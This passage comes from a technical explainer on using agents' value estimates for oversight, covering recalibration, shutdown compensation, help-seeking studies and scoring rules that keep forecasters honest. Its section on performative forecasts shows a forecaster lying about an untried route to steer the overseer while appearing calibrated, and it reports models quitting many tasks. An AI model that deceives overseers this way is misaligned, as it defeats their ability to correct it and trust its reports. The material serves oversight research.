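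Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, is the off-policy counterpart of the extra head and trains a critic for the new policy on the old records. When the states and actions fit in a table and the records cover those the new policy would reach, the estimate's squared error grows with the square of the task's length instead of exponentially. If the critic cannot represent the true values, the estimate also has a bias that more records will not remove. Yin and colleagues explain that, with very many states and no further assumptions, no method avoids exponential growth in the error.

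### Running the agent and counting

Running the agent and counting its successes gives an estimate of its success rate without importance weights or a critic. With 100 attempts, the standard error is at most five percentage points, whether each attempt takes ten steps or 10,000. The estimate reflects interruptions, side effects and anything else that affects the outcome, as long as someone checks the results and the test conditions match those of later use.

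Counting deliveries is expensive and risky, and it gives only an average. A count of 90 deliveries in 100 trips does not show which trip will fail, and it is weak evidence about rare harm. If the robot causes an accident on 3% of trips, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no accidents in 100 trips.

A few real trials can be combined with many estimates. *PERRY* (2025) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which averages the predictions for a large set of cases and then adds the average error on a smaller set with known outcomes:

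(average prediction) + (average of outcome − prediction)

Suppose the critic's estimates average 7.0 over 10,000 planned trips. The robot makes 100 of them, chosen at random, and earns 8.9 on average where the critic predicted 6.9. Adding the difference of 2.0 to the critic's overall average gives a corrected average of 9.0. A shift common to all the estimates, such as a constant bonus, cancels out. If the estimates explain half of the variance in the outcomes, the standard error is about 0.21, compared with 0.30 from averaging the 100 outcomes alone. If the estimates are uninformative, the method is no better than that simple average. It does not correct the forecasts for individual trips.

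*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this method to robots, using simulated trials as the predictions. The researchers choose the environments for real trials at random, so that the errors they measure there are representative of the errors in the other environments.

Even when an agent can be run freely, building a model from its runs can be more efficient than averaging their results. Yin and colleagues show that in small tabular problems, a model that uses every step of the same runs eventually gives a more accurate estimate of the average result. Averaging the results directly is still safer when nobody knows whether the model is right.

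### Recalibration on held-out outcomes

Recalibration gives a forecast for each estimate rather than one average. The overseer collects outcomes that the critic did not train on, groups them by the critic's estimate, and replaces each estimate with the success rate of its group. If 180 of 200 such trips with an estimate near 7 ended in a delivery, a new estimate of 7 becomes a 90% chance of delivery. The overseer does not need to know whether the distortion came from a penalty, pessimism or a badly trained critic.

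Recalibration can't separate states that have the same estimate. With an ideal shaping potential, a perfect agent's estimate is 0 everywhere, so recalibration would assign every state the overall success rate. Methods that assume a higher estimate means a higher chance of success also fail where shaping gives a worse state a higher estimate, as it did when the robot's estimate rose from 3 to 4 after a wrong turn.

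The conversion from estimates to success rates also stops working when the relationship between them changes:

- **The penalty weight changes.** When λ rose from 4 to 8 in the earlier example, the estimate for route A fell from 7 to 5. The overseer would then look up the wrong success rate.
- **The policy changes.** An estimate of 7 came from a robot that delivered 90% of parcels and broke a vase on half its trips. After further training, the same estimate could come from one that breaks nothing and delivers 70%. The old conversion would still give 90%.
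- **The tasks change.** Suppose the robot delivers successfully to 90% of houses and 50% of flats, and the critic cannot tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, the recalibrated forecast is 70%. If nine in ten parcels then go to flats, the real rate is 54%.

The same thing happened in experiments described earlier, where a maths critic's best cut-off shifted during training and a probe's calibration worsened on unrelated questions.

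Giving the critic more information can help when the tasks change. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train in many versions of an environment at once. A critic that can't tell which version it is in learns the average value across them, weighted by how often each occurs. The researchers gave the critic, but not the policy, a label for the version. In 16 video games, a critic with a separate head for each version raised the average normalised score on new levels by 40.8%. They measured the policy's performance, not the accuracy of the critic's forecasts, and such a critic can't forecast values for a new version because it has no head for it.

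An overseer can also recalibrate using the predicted harm and the current λ along with the estimate. This reduces the damage from a change in λ, but needs more data. With ten groups of 100 outcomes each, the forecast for a group with a 90% success rate still has a standard error of three percentage points. The overseer also has to collect new outcomes after a major change to the agent.

### Corrections for each modification

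| Modification | Correction | Data needed | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Add Φ(s), and subtract the expected final potential if it is not 0 | The potential the critic trained on | Critic error, and delay after the potential changes |
| Bonus without a potential | Subtract the expected future bonus | Bonuses recorded separately | Error in the predicted bonus |
| Harm or side-effect penalty | Add λ times the expected cost, or use a task head | Costs or task rewards recorded separately | Error in the predicted cost, multiplied by λ, or error in the task head |
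| Ranked safety heads | Read the task head alone | Task outcomes, including refused actions | Error in the task head |
| Compensation for shutdown | Subtract the expected compensation and add the expected reward after a stop | How often people stop the agent, and what happens next | Changes in when people stop it |
| Fixed reward for an event the agent cannot affect | Fit a head to outcomes during the event | Outcomes during the event | Large if the event is rare |
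| Reward for neutrality about run length | Fit a head to the unscaled task reward | Results and frequency of each run length | Changes in how often the agent chooses each length |
| Learning rule that ignores interruptions | Fit a head to what really happens, or reweight old records | Interrupted runs, and stopping probabilities for reweighting | Few examples of rare interruptions, and high variance in long tasks |
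| KL penalty | Add β times the expected remaining log-ratios, or use a task head | Log-ratios or task rewards recorded separately | Error in the predicted KL cost or task reward |
| Rescaled or clipped reward | Reverse the scaling; clipping requires the original scores | The scaling constants, or unclipped scores | None from fixed scaling, but clipping without the original scores is irreversible |
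| Deliberate pessimism | Report the average and spread separately, or recalibrate | Several critics' outputs, or new outcomes | Errors the critics share, and actions nobody has tried |
| Training that inflates a language model's stated confidence | Recalibrate, or reward accurate forecasts | Checked outcomes on similar tasks | New kinds of task, and mistakes by the checker |

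## What overseers can decide with the estimate, and how using it changes it

An overseer can use an agent's value estimate to choose between actions, track progress, decide when to help or stop the agent, compare two versions of the agent, and work out how much value a shutdown would lose. Most safety modifications make the estimate unreliable for some of these decisions but not others. Acting on the estimate can also change it. A forecaster scored only on accuracy does best when the overseer picks actions with predictable results, so it may score higher by making the best action look bad.

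### Which decisions survive which modifications

Choosing among proposed actions only requires a correct ranking within one state, while tracking progress requires comparisons between states.

To decide whether to ask a human for help, a delivery robot must forecast the value of making the trip itself. Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 10, a human courier delivers 95% of parcels, and an hour of the courier's time costs 2. Asking is then worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, so the robot should ask whenever its own trip is worth less. If deliberate pessimism lowers its estimate for a route worth 9 to 6, the robot asks needlessly and loses 1.5. If its critic estimates 9 for a route worth 5, the robot does not ask and loses 2.5.

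An overseer also needs a forecast to stop an agent at a threshold. The overseer might stop any trip with an estimate below 5 to avoid a likely failure. An upper threshold can catch errors in the estimate itself, because an estimate of 13 must be wrong if the parcel is worth 10.

To compare two versions of an agent, the overseer needs both estimates to be distorted by the same amount. At the depot, this is true of two robots shaped with the same potential, since both estimates are 6 too low. The distortions may differ between two language models trained with a KL penalty. If the first model succeeds 80% of the time with an expected penalty of 0.3, and the second succeeds 70% of the time with an expected penalty of 0.1, perfect critics output 0.5 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the model that succeeds less often gets the higher estimate.

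The value lost in a shutdown is the value of continuing minus the value of stopping, so an error that shifts both by the same amount cancels out. At the depot, the shaped robot values continuing at 3 and stopping at −6, which gives the correct difference of 9. A robot with shutdown compensation values both at 9, so every shutdown appears to lose nothing. Its value for continuing undisturbed is still correct, so an overseer can subtract a separate estimate of the value after a stop. If a courier then delivers half the parcels, for a value of 5, the shutdown loses 9 − 5 = 4.

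The table shows what an overseer can decide from the uncorrected estimate. Every row except the last assumes a perfect critic.

| Modification | Choose an action | Track progress | Ask for help, or stop at a threshold | Compare two versions | Find the cost of a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Yes | No | No | Yes, with the same potential | Yes |
| Harm penalty | For success and harm combined | No | For success and harm combined | Combined, with the same weight | For success and harm combined |
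| Compensation for shutdown | If nobody stops the agent | If nobody stops the agent | If nobody stops the agent | If nobody stops either agent | No, the difference is always 0 |
| Learning rule that ignores interruptions | If nobody stops the agent | If nobody stops the agent | If nobody stops the agent | If nobody stops either agent | Yes, if no later stops would follow |
| Reward for neutrality about run length | Within one run length | No | No | No | No |
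| KL penalty in the reward | Not reliably | No | No, too low | No | No, too low |
| Deliberate pessimism | Not reliably | Not reliably | As a lower bound, if one is proved | No | Not reliably |
| A language model's stated confidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence until near the end | No, usually too high | No | No, usually too high |

The corrections in the previous section can change many of these answers to yes, and a calibration reward can let overseers apply thresholds to the agent's stated confidence on familiar tasks.

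### Agents that ask for help or quit

A good estimate helps only if the agent weighs it against what it loses by asking for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models and 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or from an expert. Consulting the expert reduced the score by a fixed amount, plus a penalty for waiting. The researchers measured each model's confidence separately and calibrated it so they could calculate when asking was worthwhile.

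The models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no waiting charge, the rate ranged from 38% to 98% across models for the questions they were least sure of, and from 0% to 52% for those they were most sure of. But the value of the help had little effect on how often they asked. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4 to +6. At the highest waiting charge, the models still asked 21% to 94% of the time, even though a correct expert answer earned at most −0.5 points and a model's own wrong answer earned 0.

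The models chose poorly partly because they had trouble calculating expected scores. In a version with numbers only, they picked the better option in 59% to 69% of trials when they had to work out the scores themselves, and in 83% to nearly 100% when the prompt supplied them. But in one setting, supplying the scores during question answering lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 6 to 36 points.

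You et al. let a simple external rule decide in place of the models. On 2,000 trivia questions, with the answers held fixed, the rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A second rule, which used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence about the particular question, did equally well. The gain therefore came from comparing expected scores correctly, and the question-by-question estimates added nothing measurable.

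Agents that plan with explicit probabilities are better at deciding when help is worth the lost reward. In *Learning to Trust* (2025), agents lost 1 unit of reward for each suggestion they requested, and they mostly stopped asking when the adviser gave poor advice. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned to predict how well it would do alone and how much a person would help. It asked mainly when it expected to make little progress alone, and it outperformed simple threshold rules in simulation.

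An agent's internal signals can also fail to show when it needs help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agents ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let an agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it asked mostly after reaching the wall, when it had already missed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better.

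To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained a helper on the test levels to decide when to ask. A helper given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was absent, which suggests that those features do not represent the coin at all. They did not test the critic's estimates. But in training, reaching the wall had always meant reaching the coin, so a critic trained on those levels could easily output a high value for an agent that had just run past the coin.

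Some systems avoid numerical estimates. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) asks for help once it has failed more than three subtasks in a row, where a failure means running out of steps. No reward term can distort this count, but the agent has to fail several times before it asks.

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models the option to quit 144 simulated tasks with risks such as sending money to the wrong account. Mentioning the option alone raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Instructing the models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, while average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A language model assigned the scores. Under this instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks, GPT-5 quit 12% and Llama 3.1 8B quit none. Because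 the wording had a large effect, a decision to quit reflects the instructions as well as the risk, so an overseer cannot convert it into a chance of failure.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

When an overseer acts on a forecast, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose a parcel arrives if and only if someone helps the robot, and the overseer sends help whenever the forecast chance of arrival is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, because the overseer sends help and the parcel arrives, while any other forecast is too high, because no help comes.

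*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that making a separate forecast for each of the overseer's possible actions solves this problem, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Here the correct forecasts are 100% with help and 0% without it, and they stay correct whatever the overseer does.

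Separate forecasts create a new problem because the overseer can test only the forecast for the action it takes. Suppose route A succeeds 50% of the time and route B succeeds 10% of the time. The overseer takes the route with the higher forecast, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared error. As shown in the discussion of calibration rewards, an honest forecast of p has an average penalty of p(1 − p).

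| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Route taken | Average penalty | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 10% (honest) | A | 0.25 | 50% |
| 5% (false) | 10% (honest) | B | 0.09 | 10% |

The forecaster does better by lying about route A, and the overseer can't discover the lie because nobody takes that route. The overseer's records contain only forecasts of 10% for a different route, which succeeds 10% of the time, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated.

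Lying to steer the robot to the worse of two routes lowers the forecaster's penalty only if the routes' chances of success add up to less than 100%, because the penalty p(1 − p) is highest at 50% and falls equally on both sides. The robot's usual routes succeed 90% and 80% of the time, giving penalties of 0.09 and 0.16, so an honest forecaster gets the lower penalty. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where even the best option often fails. For estimates of total reward, the average squared error of an honest forecast is the variance of the return. This gives the forecaster an incentive to favour a route that always earns 3 over one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, although the second averages 5.

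Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike removes this problem for a single forecaster if the overseer always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues proved more broadly that ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts, even for the action the overseer takes, if the rule's designer does not know how forecasts affect the overseer's choice.

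An ordinary critic does not necessarily learn to steer decisions through its estimates, because its update treats the recorded action as given and gives it no credit for influencing that choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways an incentive to steer could arise anyway. A model might search internally for the prediction with the best expected score, developers might repeatedly keep the models that scored best, or a model trained on historical data might start to steer once it can influence results. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model's stated forecasts creates the incentive directly if those forecasts also determine which task the model gets.

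### Ways to keep a forecaster honest

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, have the overseer choose at random, with some chance of taking every action, and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the overseer takes route A 90% of the time and route B 10% of the time. An honest forecaster's average penalty is

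0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.34

The probabilities cancel, so the total is 0.34 however the overseer divides its choices. Steering no longer helps, and a false forecast of 5% for route A raises the penalty by 0.20. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If the assistant might pick any question and gives more weight to those picked less often, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

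The overseer must sometimes take an action it expects to be bad, which in this example lowers deliveries from 50% to 46%. Reducing the chance of choosing route B to 1% limits the loss to 0.4 percentage points but multiplies every penalty on that route by 100, so a forecaster who honestly gives route B a 10% chance of success receives a penalty of 81 if it succeeds. Hudson objects that people cannot credibly commit to taking a disastrous action, even rarely, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Chen and colleagues proved that a market of forecasters cannot avoid this randomness if every forecast must be strictly honest. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same weighting to learning agents that advise on repeated choices.

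Boeken and colleagues offer a method that removes the advantage of predictable actions from the score without using random choice. The overseer repeats an action under the same forecast, compares the forecast with the observed success rate, and subtracts the error expected from chance. An honest forecast then has an average penalty of 0 on either route. The overseer needs at least two results for each action it takes, and the forecaster is still not penalized for being wrong about actions nobody takes.

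Another approach is to pay the forecaster in proportion to the overseer's outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, describe this as giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project. Suppose each share pays the robot's reward, and the price rises with each purchase so that q shares cost q²/2 in total. For a route with an expected reward of m, the forecaster's expected profit is

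qm − q²/2

The forecaster's expected profit is highest at q = m, so the number of shares it buys equals the reward it actually expects. It buys 5 shares on route A, for an expected profit of 12.5, and 1 share on route B, for an expected profit of 0.5, so it recommends route A.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if a rule always gives a forecaster an incentive to recommend the best action, it can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, its expected value to the overseer. Under such a rule, the forecaster would have no strict incentive to distinguish a route that always earns 5 from one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, though an overseer worried about rare disasters needs that information.

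The overseer also has to measure how good the outcome was. Hudson argues that this is hard in general and can fail if the outcome changes what the overseer wants or its ability to report honestly. But the overseer doesn't need a complete formula in advance, because it can grade the result afterwards. Grading only on deliveries would bring back an older problem. A forecaster rewarded for deliveries gets less reward when someone stops the robot, so it may steer the overseer away from routes with a checkpoint.

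Boeken and colleagues proved that adding a small reward for accuracy to the reward for success keeps the forecast for the chosen action honest without affecting the recommendation, as long as the accuracy reward is smaller than the gap in value between any two actions. The calibration reward from Damani and colleagues has a similar form: 1 for success or 0 for failure, minus the squared error of the forecast. An honest forecaster receives on average 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on route A and 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 on route B, so the combined reward favours the better route even though its accuracy term alone would favour the worse one.

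Hudson keeps the scoring rule neutral between outcomes but adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the two scores add up to zero. If both are honest, both score 0 on either route, so neither gains when the overseer takes the route that is easier to predict. The overseer judges each route by the more favourable of its two forecasts and takes the route that looks best.

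Suppose both forecasters put route A at 5% to steer the overseer to route B. If one of them raises its forecast for route A to 50%, the overseer takes that route. That forecaster's average squared error is 0.25 and its rival's is 0.45, so it gains 0.20 and the rival loses the same amount. Inflating the forecast for a bad route fails for the same reason. If one forecaster puts route B at 90%, the overseer takes it, and an honest rival gains 0.64.

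Hudson proved that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its forecasts, the overseer takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. Any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all forecasters, all actions and all outcomes alike must be zero-sum. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If two copies of one model both wrongly put route A at 5%, neither would correct the other. The method also assumes that forecasters aim only to maximize their scores. If both instead aimed to get the robot onto route B, they could make the same false forecast and still score 0, although each would be giving up a chance to outscore the other.

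Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with forecasters who have a stake in the decision. The overseer compensates them for whatever they lose when it takes an action they dislike, much as an indifference term compensates an agent for being shut down. Chen and colleagues point out that Boutilier assumes the decision does not affect the event being forecast.

Hudson tested the zero-sum method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let models improve their scores by influencing the simulated overseer's choice. Models with an ordinary accuracy objective became very accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all actions improved early but then fell sharply, and the overseer's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, accuracy across all actions and the overseer's results both kept improving.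 This objective also stopped a model that had already learned to influence the overseer's choice from doing so, and it worked fastest when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the model. Nobody has yet shown the same effect on real-world data.

### Whether a critic shows the actor's beliefs

In many agents, the critic shares a network with the actor, the output that chooses actions. In work on corrigible goals, Hudson argues that one can reasonably interpret the critic's predictions as the actor's beliefs, because both outputs have access to the same information and processing. Hudson's method further supports this view because the critic's predictions also set the actor's reward. If the critic overrates a route, training pushes the actor toward it.

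The opposing view is that a value estimate trained to help learning need not guide the agent's actions. In an ordinary actor-critic system, developers can delete the critic after training and the agent behaves exactly as before. Even when the actor and critic share layers, they can use different information from them, so closing a bridge might change the critic's estimate without affecting the actor's choices.

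Earlier results partly support both sides. The two robots in Wiewiora's proof chose routes in the same way even though their estimates for route A were 3 and 9, so the size of an estimate can be irrelevant to behaviour. But a Q-learning agent chooses actions by comparing its estimates, so the differences between them do affect its behaviour. The CoinRun agents suggest a limit on both views. If a network does not represent the coin, a critic that uses the same features cannot reveal what the agent has missed.

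The most direct test would be to change the estimate inside the network. You et al. used one such method, activation patching, to study a model's requests for help. They replaced some of the model's activations with those recorded for the same question under a different cost or wording, and measured whether the model leaned more or less toward asking. In 18 of 36 comparisons, patching in either direction shifted the decision as predicted. However, they patched information about costs and wording rather than a critic's estimate.

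Researchers could find the activity in the delivery robot's shared layers that raises or lowers the critic's estimate for route A, then change that activity without changing the camera images. If the actor then avoids route A when the estimate falls and returns to it when the estimate rises, the actor's choice and the critic's estimate depend on the same internal forecast. If the estimate falls from 9 to 3 and the robot drives as before, the critic's estimate is not affecting its driving. A control with random changes of the same size would show whether the robot was just reacting to the disruption.

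Researchers could also look for cases where the actor's choices disagree with the critic's estimates. Suppose the robot has learned that it can hand over any parcel for a guaranteed reward of 6, and its critic estimates the value of finishing the trip at 9. If the robot keeps handing over parcels, it is not acting on the critic's estimate. Repeating the test with a critic on a separate network would show whether shared layers matter, since a separate critic might predict the actor's choices just as well.

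When a robot takes a bad route, a critic's estimate of 9 is evidence of an honest mistake only if the actor was relying on the same forecast. An overseer who wants to know why the robot took that route therefore needs to find out whether the actor relied on it. If the overseer only wants to know whether a parcel will arrive, they can skip this question and check the estimate against outcomes to see whether it is a good forecast.
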